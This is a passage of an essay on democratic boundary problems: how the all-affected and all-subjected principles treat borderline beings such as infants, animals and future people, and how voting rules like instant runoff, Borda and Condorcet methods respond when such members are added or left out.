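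Better measurement would not remove this vagueness. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), suggests measuring a person's stake as the largest difference in value to that person between the possible outcomes. Even with exact figures, somebody would have to choose the smallest stake that entitles someone to a vote. Weighting votes by stake would avoid the cutoff but would require a figure for the octopus's stake. Theorists also disagree about which effects to count. Lagerspetz thinks only harms can create a right to participate, whereas Arrhenius includes people who stand to gain.

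Finally, the principle could refer to actual, probable or possible effects. Suppose a council votes to allow a chemical plant that might leak, but it never does. If only actual effects count, the risk of a leak gave neighbours no claim to vote, though nobody could have known this at the time. If probable effects count, the council has to decide how probable a leak must be. If possible effects count, everyone the worst possible leak could reach has a claim.

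How large an effect must be for someone to count is mildly indeterminate, in Birch's terms. Whether actual, probable or possible effects matter is closer to radical indeterminacy, because the three readings draw the line in very different places. That choice is indeterminate, though, only if no argument favours one reading over the others.

### Goodin's argument for including everyone

Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argued in 2007 that only the reading based on possible effects is coherent. Lagerspetz agrees, although he sees this as a reason not to use the principle for drawing boundaries. The argument goes as follows:

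1. Whom a decision actually affects depends on which option wins.
2. Which option wins depends on who votes, so nobody can use the actual effects to decide who should vote.
3. The electorate should therefore include everyone whom any of the options would affect.
4. The options depend on the agenda, and somebody has to decide what goes on it.
5. Almost anything could go on the agenda, since a dollar or an hour spent on one project could have gone to something else.
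6. The electorate should therefore include everyone whom any possible proposal could affect.

Goodin concludes that, ideally, nearly every person on Earth should have a vote on nearly every decision, wherever people make it.

A made-up example shows how serious the circularity in the first two steps can be. A town of 100 people must choose between a dam, which would flood the land of ten villagers, and a road, which would cut through the land of ten farmers. Either project would affect the whole town. Fifty-two townspeople prefer the dam and 48 prefer the road. All the villagers prefer the road, and all the farmers prefer the dam.

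| Who votes | Votes for the dam | Votes for the road | Winner | Whom the winner affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town only | 52 | 48 | Dam | Town and villagers |
| Town and villagers | 52 | 58 | Road | Town and farmers |
| Town and farmers | 62 | 48 | Dam | Town and villagers |
| All 120 people | 62 | 58 | Dam | Town and villagers |

In every row, the electorate differs from the group the result affects. If only actual effects count, this decision has no right electorate.

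Arrhenius avoids the circle by comparing the options with each other instead of with the status quo. The villagers keep their land under one option and lose it under the other, so they have something at stake whichever wins, and so do the farmers. All 120 people should vote, and the town can work this out in advance. He was replying to David Miller, who argued that the only safe way out of the circle was to include every human being. Arrhenius calls this a false dichotomy, because the town can include everyone with a stake in the choice it faces and leave out people who would have had a stake only in some other choice. Alternatively, it could adjust people's influence to the probability that they have something at stake, which would give most of the world almost no influence.

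This is a good answer to the first three steps, but it takes the agenda as given. Suppose the town could also spend the money on a clinic abroad. The clinic's patients would have a large stake if it were on the agenda, and the townspeople have a reason to keep it off. Arrhenius counts control of the agenda as a form of influence, so he needs an account of who should share it. If everyone with a stake in any conceivable agenda should share it, the electorate becomes as large as Goodin's. Taking probabilities into account would keep it smaller, but the clinic may be an unlikely option only because its patients have no say.

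Goodin's version removes two of the three sources of vagueness for people who are alive now. For each of them, some conceivable proposal would have a large effect, so they all qualify wherever the minimum lies, and nobody has to estimate how likely the proposal is. But the electorate is still limited to beings with interests, and it is as vague as before which beings those are. This vagueness also matters in more votes, because Goodin's version raises the question every time, whereas a narrower version would let a town choosing its bus routes ignore whether octopuses have interests, since buses don't affect them.

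Goodin thinks including too many people does no harm, because those with nothing at stake will abstain or vote at random, and random votes cancel out. Lagerspetz objects that people often vote on prejudice, on trivial or mistaken interests, or on "nosy" preferences about how others live. In his example, a million people with no stake in a decision could overrule the thousand who have one.

Truly random votes would not reliably cancel out either. If a million people voted by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides would typically be several hundred votes or more. The thousand people with a stake would then lose about 16% of the time even if they all agreed. If they split 600 to 400, their majority would lose about 42% of the time.

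Goodin accepts that a world electorate is impractical and proposes looking for the nearest feasible approximation. In his paper in Bowman's collection, he argues that local electorates used to be a reasonable approximation, because people mostly affected their neighbours, and that globalisation has made them a worse one. Lagerspetz doubts that the ideal can guide the search. If all of humanity cannot vote on an issue, it doesn't follow that a whole country should vote on it rather than a village, since the reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one.

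### Being bound by the law

The main rival is the all-subjected principle. *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* (2020) gives one version, on which people have a right to take part in a democratic decision if and only if they are subject to it. Lagerspetz finds the idea in Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women had the right to go to the scaffold, they should also have the right to enter the Legislative Assembly.

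Arrhenius disagrees with the claim, often made by supporters of this principle, that it gives the vote to roughly the people who already have it. On a natural reading, a law binds anyone who would be liable to prosecution for breaking it, so Sweden's seat-belt law binds him even if he never gets into a car. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone in the world, because anyone who went there and broke it could face prosecution.

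In *Enfranchising all subjected*, a working paper in Bowman's collection, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) look for a reading that avoids this. They distinguish two ways of understanding a law's conditions. On a narrow reading of the seat-belt law, only people who drive in Sweden have a duty to wear a belt. On a wide reading, everyone in the world has a duty to wear one if they drive in Sweden, although most of them never need to act on it.

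The wide reading gives everyone a vote, while the narrow reading leaves out too many people. Under the narrow reading, only foreigners would have had a vote on the old British law that made foreigners register with the police, and polluters, but not the people who drink the water, would vote on a pollution law. A mixed reading, which is narrow about where people are and wide about what they do, comes closest to existing practice. But it takes for granted the borders that the principle was supposed to justify.

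Being subject to a country's laws is also a matter of degree. Someone who spends a week in South Africa every few years seems too briefly subject to its laws to have a vote, while someone who spends six months there every year seems to qualify. No exact number of days marks the boundary between them. Miller has suggested including outsiders if a significant proportion of the laws apply to them, but there is no straightforward way to count laws, since one statute with ten clauses can impose the same duties as ten statutes. Goodin and Arrhenius conclude that the best way to resolve the all-subjected principle's difficulties might be to treat it as part of the all-affected interests principle, counting subjection to law as one way a decision can affect someone.

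The vagueness takes another form when having a say depends on being able to follow laws. In 1830 the English writer William Cobbett defended denying the vote to the insane by arguing that the law "demands no duty at their hands" and that they could not violate it. The same reasoning excludes infants and octopuses. But children learn to follow rules gradually, so there is no exact day on which a child becomes able to obey or break a law. England sets the age of criminal responsibility at ten and Scotland at twelve, and both are admissible sharpenings of "able to follow laws".

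If "subject to" means only that officials can use force on a being, the principle includes many more beings. Officials can seize a dog that bites, and a court can remove a baby from its parents, even though neither the dog nor the baby has broken a law.

The two principles can be vague about different beings. An octopus may be a borderline case of having interests, but it clearly has no legal duties. A nine-year-old child clearly has interests but may be a borderline case of being able to have legal duties.

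### Four test cases

The table applies both principles to a decision that would make a large difference to each being's life, if it has interests at all.

| Being | All-affected interests principle | All-subjected principle |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign resident | Clear member | Clear member, though a frequent visitor may be borderline |
| Future person | Disputed | Depends on how soon and how certainly the law must apply |
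| Infant | Clear member | Outsider if members need legal duties, member if force is enough |
| Animal | Member if it clearly has interests, borderline if that is indeterminate | Outsider if members need legal duties, member if force is enough |

Foreign residents are the easiest case. Both principles favour giving them a vote, though most countries deny them one in national elections.

Infants have interests but cannot vote, so it is an open question how to include them. In *Give Parents the Vote*, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) propose that parents vote on their children's behalf. They note that children make up 23% of American citizens and already count when officials draw electoral districts. Including infants also raises the question of whether fetuses count. If a baby born at 36 weeks has interests, then a fetus of the same age with a similar brain presumably has them too, unless birth itself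 makes the difference. This conditional would be a penumbral constraint linking the two cases.

Representatives could also vote on behalf of animals. *Should animals have voting rights?* (2024), a news release from Oxford University Press, describes Ioan-Radu Motoarcă's proposal to do this. People already act for animals named as plaintiffs in many US federal lawsuits. If it is unclear how a policy would affect animals, their representatives could abstain until scientists agree, or vote according to their best judgement. This is sensible when the policy's effects are unknown, but less helpful when it is indeterminate whether the animal has interests at all.

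The philosopher Robert Nozick argued against the principle using Thidwick, a moose from a children's book who carries other animals in his antlers. Nozick asked whether they could outvote Thidwick when he wanted to cross a lake to find more food. Arrhenius replies that the passengers should have a vote, and perhaps a veto, if they are conscious and mentally competent and their lives depend on the outcome while Thidwick merely wants greener grass. If a passenger were an octopus, there might be no fact about whether it was conscious and mentally competent.

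Future people seem to be a serious problem for the all-affected interests principle, because they can't take part in present decisions that apparently affect them. Tännsjö answers that political decisions hardly affect distant generations at all. He divides future people into three kinds:

- Necessary people will exist whichever way the decision goes. There are hardly any after a few generations, because major policies change who has children with whom, and when.
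- Actual people will exist because of the decision. It has not made them worse off, since otherwise other people would have existed in their place.
- Merely possible people would have existed if the decision had gone differently. They never exist, so it is hard to see how the decision could affect them.

Audiences objected that future people, whoever they turn out to be, have a common interest in the safe disposal of nuclear waste. Tännsjö replies that if careless disposal leads to different people being born, and their lives are still worth living, none of them has reason to wish we had acted otherwise. He thinks that careless disposal may still be wrong, but that voters should treat it as a moral question, not as a matter of adding up interests.

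His argument is least convincing when a decision creates people whose lives are miserable. He accepts that they could ask why we did this to them, but he finds it hard to say that creating them affects them. Anyone who thinks a terrible life can be worse for a person than no life will disagree. The argument also doesn't exclude a fetus at 36 weeks, which already exists whatever the outcome of most votes.

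Tännsjö also considers representing all possible people. Suppose one policy would produce ten billion very happy people, and another would produce eleven billion different people with lives barely worth living. If every possible person had one vote, the second policy would win. Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake would reverse this result, but the second policy would still win if its population were large enough. Weighted voting would then favor the same outcomes as total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being.

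Lagerspetz excludes future people for a different reason. He thinks only beings able to act politically can have a right to participate, and that people who don't exist yet can't authorise anyone to represent them. A spokesperson for them might improve decisions, but would not be exercising their rights. Infants and octopuses can't authorise anyone either, so this reasoning would exclude them too.

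The all-subjected principle is difficult to apply because most laws have no expiry date and will eventually apply to people not yet born. Goodin and Arrhenius point out that supporters must say how soon, and how certainly, a law has to apply to someone for that person to have a claim to vote on it. Thomas Jefferson suggested that every law naturally expires after nineteen years, because by then most of the people alive when it was made have died.

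### Whether an effect creates a right

Some critics deny that being affected gives anyone a right to a say. Nozick's best-known example is a woman who receives four proposals of marriage. Her choice matters greatly to all four men, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius replies that the woman has by far the most important interest and should have a veto. The suitors can have their say by making their case, which she is free to ignore. This reply makes the principle more flexible, but it doesn't explain why being affected should entitle someone to any influence.

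One possible reason to give affected people a say is that they need it to protect their interests. Fung and Gray summarise Anna Stilz's objection that a minority such as the Navajo may have too few votes to defend itself. Secure rights might protect such a group better. Likewise, an infant gains more from a law against neglect than from one vote among millions.

Self-government is another possible reason to give affected people a say. Angell and Huseby argue that people should author their own lives, and therefore at least co-author the collective decisions that affect them. Stilz replies that giving outsiders a vote can undermine the self-government of a group with shared values and priorities. Valentini thinks she should have had a say in the Brexit referendum because she contributed to British society, and that being affected by the result was not enough by itself.

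Appealing to overall welfare doesn't clearly support a right either. Giving a vote to people with something at stake may lead to better decisions, but sometimes a well-informed official would serve those people better.

*Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues that the case for global democracy doesn't specify what is wrong with being affected. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery suffers a real loss but has no obvious complaint about not having had a vote.

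Arrhenius defends the principle by its fit with our judgements about cases. He imagines a US referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. Americans vote for the border. It seems clear that something has gone wrong, and according to the principle, this is because the Mexicans had no say. But the example doesn't establish that explanation. The Mexicans also have a right not to be poisoned, so the test would be wrong even if they had voted and lost.

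Fung and Gray describe more modest uses of the principle. It can serve as a warning sign, so that when a decision harms people who had no influence over it, we look for an injustice that some other theory may explain better. The principle's vagueness causes little trouble here because nobody has to draw up an exact list of members. An aggregation rule does need such a list. Which beings are borderline depends on why effects are supposed to matter. If the purpose is to protect interests, an infant is a clear member and an octopus may be borderline. If the purpose is self-government, both are outside, and the borderline cases are older children and people with advancing dementia.

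## How voting rules respond when a borderline member is added

If a being is let into the constituency when no principle settles whether it belongs, the other members lose a little influence. Whether the being itself can also end up worse off depends on the aggregation rule. In voting theory, a rule satisfies participation if joining the vote never gives a voter a worse result, by that voter's own ranking, than staying out would have.

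Majority voting between two options satisfies participation, because an extra vote for B cannot hurt B. The ten borderline members in the earlier vote all preferred B, so admitting them could not have given them a worse result. With three or more options, some widely used rules violate participation. Fishburn and Brams first observed this in 1983 and called it the no-show paradox.

### A runoff that harms the new members

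In instant-runoff voting, often called ranked-choice voting in the United States, voters rank the options. If no option has a majority of first choices, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots goes to that voter's next remaining choice. This continues until an option has a majority.

Suppose 100 clear members vote on options A, B and C. Forty rank them C>B>A, 32 rank them B>C>A, and 28 rank them A>B>C. There are also ten borderline members, perhaps older children, who all rank the options A>B>C.

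| Who votes | First choices for A | First choices for B | First choices for C | Drops out | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear members | 28 | 32 | 40 | A | B beats C by 60 to 40 |
| All 110 | 38 | 32 | 40 | B | C beats A by 72 to 38 |

Admitting the ten voters changes the winner from B, their second choice, to C, their last. Their ballots keep A in the race, so B is eliminated instead, and the 32 people who ranked B first all prefer C to A. The ten voters' preference for B over C is never counted because their ballots stay with A.

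B is also the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Before the ten join, B beats C by 60 to 40 and A by 72 to 28. Afterwards, it beats C by 70 to 40 and A by 72 to 38. All ten prefer B to C, yet adding them makes C win.

McCune and Wilson (2024), in *The Negative Participation Paradox in Three-Candidate Instant Runoff Elections*, give a formula for how many new voters produce this reversal. In the example, more than four must join to lift A above B in the first round (32 − 28 = 4), and fewer than 44 if C is still to beat A in the final (40 + 32 − 28 = 44), so C wins with any number from five to 43. With 45 or more, the newcomers would get their first choice. If the organisers admit the ten in a fixed order, the first three change nothing, the fourth creates a tie for last place, and C wins from the fifth onwards.

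McCune and Wilson searched 361 real instant-runoff elections and found 12 in which adding voters who ranked a losing candidate last could have made that candidate win. All 12 were among the 26 elections in which the winner was not the candidate with the most first choices. In a 2023 Minneapolis council race, Andrea Jenkins beat Soren Stevenson by 3,894 votes to 3,856 after Terry White was eliminated. If 3,000 more people had voted and ranked White first, Jenkins second and Stevenson last, Jenkins would have been eliminated and Stevenson would have won.

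McCune and Wilson acknowledge that those 3,000 people probably don't exist, and that the paradox may therefore have no bearing on whether instant runoff is a good method. Borderline members make the problem less hypothetical. The ten children in the example exist and have preferences, and the organisers must decide whether to count them.

A child or a proxy who foresaw the harm could abstain, and may not need much information to do so. Mohsin (2026), in *The No-show Paradox in Single Transferable Vote under One-dimensional Preferences*, simulated elections with five options spaced evenly along a line and voters who preferred nearer options. When three voters who ranked the second option from one end first and the end option second abstained together, they got a better result about 14% of the time, a worse one about 1% of the time, and usually the same result. But if a proxy regularly has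 good reason to withhold a being's ballot, admitting that being has given it little say.

### Rules that never harm a new member

Scoring rules satisfy participation. Under these rules, each position on a ballot is worth a fixed number of points, a higher position is never worth less than a lower one, and the option with the most points wins. Plurality voting gives one point for first place and none for any other. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

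These rules are safe because, as long as they break ties in a fixed order, adding a voter can change the winner only to an option that voter prefers. Suppose B is winning and the new voter prefers B to C. The new ballot gives B at least as many points as C, so C cannot overtake B. The same is true of every other option the new voter likes less than B.

| Rule | Winner among the 100 clear members | Winner among all 110 |
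|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C, with 40 votes | C, with 40 votes |
| Borda count | B, with 132 points to C's 112 and A's 56 | B, with 142 points to C's 112 and A's 76 |
| Instant runoff | B | C |
| Any rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one | B | B |

Plurality elects the children's last choice whether or not they vote. The rule still satisfies participation, which requires only that voting not give them a worse result than abstaining.

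Scoring rules also sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner, and no choice of points can prevent this. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the options A>B>C, and the other three rank them B>A>C, B>C>A and C>A>B respectively. A beats both B and C by three to two. But A and B each have two first places, two second places and one third place, so every scoring rule gives them the same total.

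### The limits on Condorcet rules

A Condorcet rule is one that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. There is none if, for example, three voters rank the options A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, because A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Condorcet rules differ in how they handle such cycles.

Condorcet rules can harm new members because majority preferences can cycle. Suppose B is the Condorcet winner and newcomers who all prefer B to C join. B still beats C, so C cannot become the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet rule can therefore harm newcomers who share a ranking only if there is no Condorcet winner before they join or none afterwards.

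Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and 25 voters, every Condorcet rule violates participation for some set of preferences. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) found the exact limit in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*. A Condorcet rule can satisfy participation with four options and at most 11 voters, but none can with four or more options and 12 or more voters.

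They found it by translating the question into a very long formula built from true-or-false statements, such as "A wins when the ballots are these". A SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make such a formula true, then either found a rule or showed that none existed. The rule it found for 11 voters is a table that lists a winner for each of 1,204,215 patterns of head-to-head margins, and nobody has a shorter description of it.

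The impossibility for 12 voters has a short proof. It assumes that some Condorcet rule satisfies participation and starts with ten voters. Two rank the options A>B>D>C, two D>C>A>B, three B>D>C>A and three C>A>B>D.

1. Swapping A with D and B with C leaves the set of ballots unchanged. We can therefore assume that A or B wins, because the argument for C or D is a mirror image.
2. Add two voters who rank A>B>C>D. They must not end up with something worse, so A or B still wins.
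3. Suppose A wins. Remove two of the B>D>C>A voters. A must still win, since otherwise these voters, who like A least, did themselves harm by voting. Now add a voter who ranks A>C>D>B, which cannot make A lose. But C now beats every other option by six to five, so a Condorcet rule must elect C.
4. Suppose instead that B wins after step 2. Remove one D>C>A>B voter and two C>A>B>D voters. By the same reasoning, the winner must now be B or D.
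5. If it is B, add two voters who rank B>A>C>D. B must still win, but A is now the Condorcet winner.
6. If it is D, remove one A>B>C>D voter and add three who rank D>C>B>A. D must still win, but B is now the Condorcet winner.

Every path ends in a contradiction, and none needs more than 12 voters at a time.

Familiar rules can violate participation with fewer voters. The maximin rule elects the option whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, and with four options it can violate participation with seven or more voters. Kemeny's rule elects the top option in the ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences, and it can fail with four or more. Brandt, Geist and Peters show that the limit of 12 still applies when the winner is chosen by lottery, if newcomers must always get at least as good a lottery by voting as by abstaining.

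Almost any public vote exceeds these limits. But the theorem shows only that some pattern of ballots causes trouble, and the trouble requires a cycle. McCune and Wilson note that real elections almost always have a Condorcet winner. In an ordinary election, then, being counted is much less likely to harm borderline members under a Condorcet rule than under instant runoff.

In one setting Mohsin considers, preferences fit on a line, such as a political spectrum. Each voter has a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it on either side. Cycles are then impossible, so some option is always unbeaten, and no group can get a better result from a Condorcet rule by staying away. The example with the ten children fits this pattern, with B in the middle. Instant runoff does worse when preferences fit on a line. In some of Mohsin's simulations with nine options, up to 95%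 of elections contained a group that would have gained by abstaining.

But borderline members' preferences may not fit the line that orders the clear members' preferences. Adult voters might range from those who want a harbour fully developed to those who want it left alone, with a small marina as the compromise. A proxy voting for an octopus might rank the marina last because it would be built on the octopus's den. Enough such ballots could create a cycle in majority preferences that had none before.

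Participation is also easier to satisfy with three options than with four. Moulin showed that with three, maximin with a fixed order for breaking ties satisfies it for any number of voters. Brandt, Dong and Peters show that a Condorcet rule for three options must always pick its winners from those of maximin if it meets two conditions. Doubling every ballot must leave the result unchanged, and a newcomer must never like their favourite among the new winners less than their favourite among the old ones.

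### Settling for a weaker guarantee

Organisers might accept a weaker condition than participation. Positive involvement requires only that a winning option not lose because someone who ranks it first joins. Negative involvement requires only that a losing option not win because someone who ranks it last joins. Instant runoff always satisfies positive involvement, but it violates negative involvement in the example with the ten children.

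Even positive involvement conflicts with other reasonable conditions. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no rule can satisfy all four of these:

- It elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.
- It never elects a Condorcet loser, an option that loses to every other option head to head.
- It satisfies positive involvement.
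- If several options tie, adding one suitable voter can make any of them the sole winner.

The same conclusion holds if negative involvement replaces positive involvement, or if any fixed number of extra voters may break the tie. Dropping any one of the conditions makes the others compatible. The Borda count gives up only the first, and maximin gives up only the second. If protecting borderline members matters most, either rule is reasonable, but maximin will occasionally elect an option that loses to every alternative in a head-to-head majority vote.

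A proxy may also be able to help a being by misreporting its preferences. *Condorcet's Principle and the Preference Reversal Paradox* (Peters 2017) shows that with four or more options, every Condorcet rule sometimes rewards a voter for reversing their ranking. This happens with any odd number of voters from 15 and any even number from 24. Reversing a ballot amounts to leaving the vote and rejoining with the opposite ranking, so a rule that satisfied participation would never reward it. Scoring rules never reward it. Under a Condorcet rule, a conscientious proxy might have to choose between reporting a child's preferences accurately and getting her an outcome she prefers.

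### When both groups would choose the same option

If the clear members would choose B, and the borderline members voting as a separate group would also choose B, organisers can safely avoid deciding whom to admit only if the voting rule satisfies reinforcement. Reinforcement requires that when two separate groups choose the same option, the combined group chooses it too.

Scoring rules satisfy reinforcement because each option's combined score is the sum of its scores in the two groups, so an option that comes first in both must come first overall. Instant runoff does not satisfy it. Suppose 25 borderline members join the 100 clear members from before, who elect B. Of the 25, 12 rank the options A>B>C, seven B>C>A and six C>B>A. On their own, the borderline members eliminate C and elect B by 13 to 12. When both groups vote together, A has 40 first choices, B has 39 and C has 46, so B is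 eliminated and C beats A by 85 to 40.

*Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (McCune and Wilson, 2025) describes a 2022 Alaska Senate election that Cathy Giessel won. The ballots can be divided into two groups that would each have elected Roger Holland, or divided differently into two groups that would each have elected Roselynn Cacy. If every distribution of votes over the six possible rankings is equally likely, about 25% of large three-candidate elections allow some such division. That figure overstates the risk from adding borderline members, because it counts elections where any division of the ballots has this effect, while separating clear members from borderline ones is one particular division.

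Condorcet rules fail here too. Suppose there are six clear members, with two each ranking A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. Their preferences form a symmetric cycle, so we can relabel whichever option the rule elects as A. Of three borderline members, two rank A>C>B and one ranks C>A>B. A is their Condorcet winner, so on their own they also elect A. But among all nine voters, C beats both A and B by five to four, so a Condorcet rule must elect C.

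This proof needs nine voters. Brandt, Dong and Peters used a SAT solver to show that, with three options, every Condorcet rule violates reinforcement once eight voters are available, while some versions of maximin satisfy it with up to seven. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and all options alike, the conflict begins at five voters.

Young proved in 1975 that scoring rules are the only voting rules that satisfy reinforcement while treating voters alike, treating options alike and allowing a large enough group to outweigh any fixed smaller one. Organisers who want an option chosen by two separate groups to win when the groups vote together must therefore accept that they will sometimes pass over a Condorcet winner.

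### Sums, the worst-off and unanimity

Rules that combine amounts of welfare raise a different concern. Suppose option X gives each of 100 clear members a welfare of 10 and one borderline being a welfare of 1. Option Y gives all 101 a welfare of 2. The table compares a rule that adds up welfare with a rule that picks the option whose worst-off member has the most welfare.

| Rule | Without the borderline being | With the borderline being |
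|---|---|---|
| Greatest sum | X, by 1,000 to 200 | X, by 1,001 to 202 |
| Best for the worst-off | X, by 10 to 2 | Y, by 2 to 1 |

Whether a rule maximizes total welfare or the welfare of the worst-off member, adding a being never makes the choice worse for that being. If adding the being's welfare to the total changes the choice, the new option must give that being more welfare than the old one. Under the worst-off rule, a new member can change the choice only if it would be the worst-off member under the old option and better off under the new one.

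The sum and the worst-off rule differ in how much one admission can affect the result. If Y replaces X, the borderline being gains 1 and the clear members lose 8 each, or 800 in total. It would take 801 such beings to make Y the better option under the sum, but one is enough under the worst-off rule.

Someone who gives absolute priority to the worst-off might accept an 80% loss of welfare for the clear members if the being clearly belonged. That loss is harder to accept when no fact settles whether the being belongs, because it then results from moving an arbitrary line. The problem may also recur in every decision. If a simple animal's welfare can never exceed 2 and everyone else's is always above that, the animal is always the worst-off member, and its interests alone determine the choice whenever the options differ for it.

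The sum has the opposite weakness. A single borderline being has almost no effect on a large total, but a large population of them can outweigh everyone else. Both rules also assume that we can measure a borderline being's welfare on the same scale as a person's, which is doubtful for an octopus.

A unanimity rule gives each member even more power, because a proposal replaces the status quo only if every member agrees. Suppose all 100 clear members support a proposal and one borderline being opposes it. The proposal passes if the organisers exclude that being and fails if they include it, however weak its objection. Any borderline member could therefore veto a proposal if admitted, and admitting more of them can never help one pass.

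Unanimity still satisfies participation, because a new member who objects gets the status quo, which it prefers, and one who agrees changes nothing. But the veto protects any existing arrangement, including one that treats borderline beings badly. If a reform would benefit nine of these beings and make a tenth worse off, the tenth can block it.

Under a unanimity rule, the effect of admitting an octopus depends on how its silence is counted. If everyone must say yes, its silence blocks every proposal. If a proposal passes as long as nobody says no, admitting the octopus changes nothing unless a proxy objects on its behalf.

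## Results that hold wherever the line is drawn

Organisers can leave open whether an octopus belongs to the constituency if the same option wins either way. Supervaluationists build their theory of vagueness on cases like this. They count a statement as true if it is true on every sharpening, that is, every acceptable way of making its vague terms precise. Fine (1975) summarises this view in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* as "truth is super-truth". Varzi (2007) points out in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* that imprecision doesn't matter when all the sharpenings agree.

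Each sharpening gives an ordinary constituency, to which the organisers can apply their usual rule. An option determinately wins if it wins under every sharpening, and determinately loses if it loses under every one. If it wins under only some, it is indeterminate whether it wins. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* applies the same idea to a person whose beliefs fit many probability functions equally well. An action is determinately permissible if it is permissible according to all of these functions. If it is permissible according to only some, it is indeterminate whether it is permissible.

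### Some option wins, but no option determinately wins

Suppose that the ten borderline members in the earlier vote must be either all included or all excluded. A wins if they are excluded, and B wins if they are included. "A wins or B wins" is true under both sharpenings, so it is determinately true that some option wins, even though neither option determinately wins.

This result has the same form as the supervaluationist claim that there is a last being admitted, though no particular being is determinately the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a concern about the "ontological honesty" of such claims, because supervaluationists assert that a threshold exists and then add that they don't really mean there is a sharp one. The same complaint would apply to an official who announced that somebody had become mayor, but nobody in particular. The announcement would not fill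 the office, but it could still be informative, because it would mean that no recount could end in a tie. With more options, it could also rule out some candidates. In the instant-runoff example, B wins without the ten children and C wins with them, so A determinately loses.

On supervaluationism, joining two indeterminate statements with "or" can produce a true statement or an indeterminate one, depending on what the statements are about. *Vagueness without truth functionality?* (Donnelly 2025) discusses this feature. "A wins or B wins" is true under both sharpenings. "B wins or the ten belong" is indeterminate, because both halves are true if the ten enter and both are false if they stay out. Many degree theorists give an "or" statement the value of its truer half, so if every half were true to degree 0.5, they would have to assign 0.5 to both statements.

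Subvaluationists reverse the supervaluationist definition and count a statement as true if it is true under at least one sharpening. If A wins under some sharpenings and B under others, then "A wins" and "B wins" are both true on their view, which doesn't help an organisation with one post to fill. Knowing which options win under at least one sharpening is still useful, because the organisation can rule out the others.

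### The test for two options

Often nothing links the borderline members, so any subset of them may enter. Checking each subset separately is unnecessary when there are only two options, x and y. Suppose that:

- a clear members prefer x, and b clear members prefer y
- p borderline members prefer x, and q borderline members prefer y

If i of the p and j of the q enter, x leads by (a − b) + i − j. The worst sharpening for x admits none of its borderline supporters and all of its borderline opponents, which reduces the lead to a − b − q. If x still leads there, it leads under every other sharpening too. So x robustly beats y exactly when

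a − b > q.

For x to win wherever the line is drawn, its lead among the clear members must exceed q, the number of borderline members who prefer y. With ten borderline opponents, A meets this condition if the clear members split 60 to 40 in its favor, a lead of 20, but not if they split 52 to 48, a lead of four. If the lead equals q, x never loses, but it ties under one sharpening.

The number p does not appear in the test because one sharpening leaves out all of A's borderline supporters, so even a thousand of them would not make A's victory more secure. They would make it harder for B to win robustly, since B's lead among the clear members would have to exceed 1,000. A robust winner therefore always has a majority of the clear members, though borderline members can prevent the candidate with that majority from winning robustly.

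### Gaps and cycles

With three or more options, organisers can run this test on every pair and list the robust results. The list may not form a ranking. Suppose 52 clear members rank the options A>B>C, 24 rank them B>C>A and 24 rank them C>A>B. Ten borderline members all rank them C>A>B, and any subset of the ten may count as members.

| Comparison | Clear members only | All ten admitted | Robust result |
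|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A by 76 to 24 | A by 86 to 24 | A beats B |
| B against C | B by 76 to 24 | B by 76 to 34 | B beats C |
| A against C | A by 52 to 48 | C by 58 to 52 | None |

A beats B and B beats C, but it does not follow that A beats C. If five or more of the ten are included, C beats A, and the majorities form a cycle.

A majority cycle can also hold wherever the line is drawn. Suppose 90 clear members divide equally among A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 to 30. Up to 29 borderline members could enter, whatever their preferences, without reversing or tying any of these results. It would then be determinate that every option loses to some other option.

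A robust cycle requires a cycle among the clear members, because one sharpening counts only them. It also requires a rule that can produce cycles, which the Borda count cannot do because it ranks options by score. If A outscores B and B outscores C under every sharpening, A also outscores C under every sharpening. A robust Borda ranking may still leave some pairs of options unranked.

### What penumbral constraints add

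Links between borderline members can turn an indeterminate result into a robust one. Suppose the clear members split 52 to 48 for A. Of the ten borderline members, the five more capable prefer A and the five less capable prefer B. If any subset of the ten may be admitted, A is not a robust winner, because B would win 53 to 52 if only the five less capable members were admitted. B wins with only that one of the 1,024 subsets, while A wins with 1,013 and ties with ten. But if admitting a member requires admitting everyone more capable, A wins wherever the line is drawn.

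If capability makes a being a member, though, that subset is not an admissible sharpening, because it includes the less capable five and excludes the more capable five. Beings must be admitted in order from most to least capable, which leaves 11 sharpenings. A wins under all of them, and the table shows five.

| Number admitted, most capable first | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
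| 0 | 52 | 48 | 4 |
| 3 | 55 | 48 | 7 |
| 5 | 57 | 48 | 9 |
| 8 | 57 | 51 | 6 |
| 10 | 57 | 53 | 4 |

Constraints can also mean that if one borderline case counts, the others do not. Fine imagines several pretenders to a throne, each a borderline case of the rightful monarch. "All of them are the rightful monarch" is false because there can be only one, even though it is indeterminate whether any given pretender is the rightful monarch.

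Suppose each branch of a political party has one vote at the party's conference, and one branch has split into two committees, with no fact about which is the original branch. The other branches prefer A by 51 to 49, and both committees prefer B. If both committees could vote, the result would be a tie. But the branch has only one vote, so A wins by 51 to 50 whichever committee casts it.

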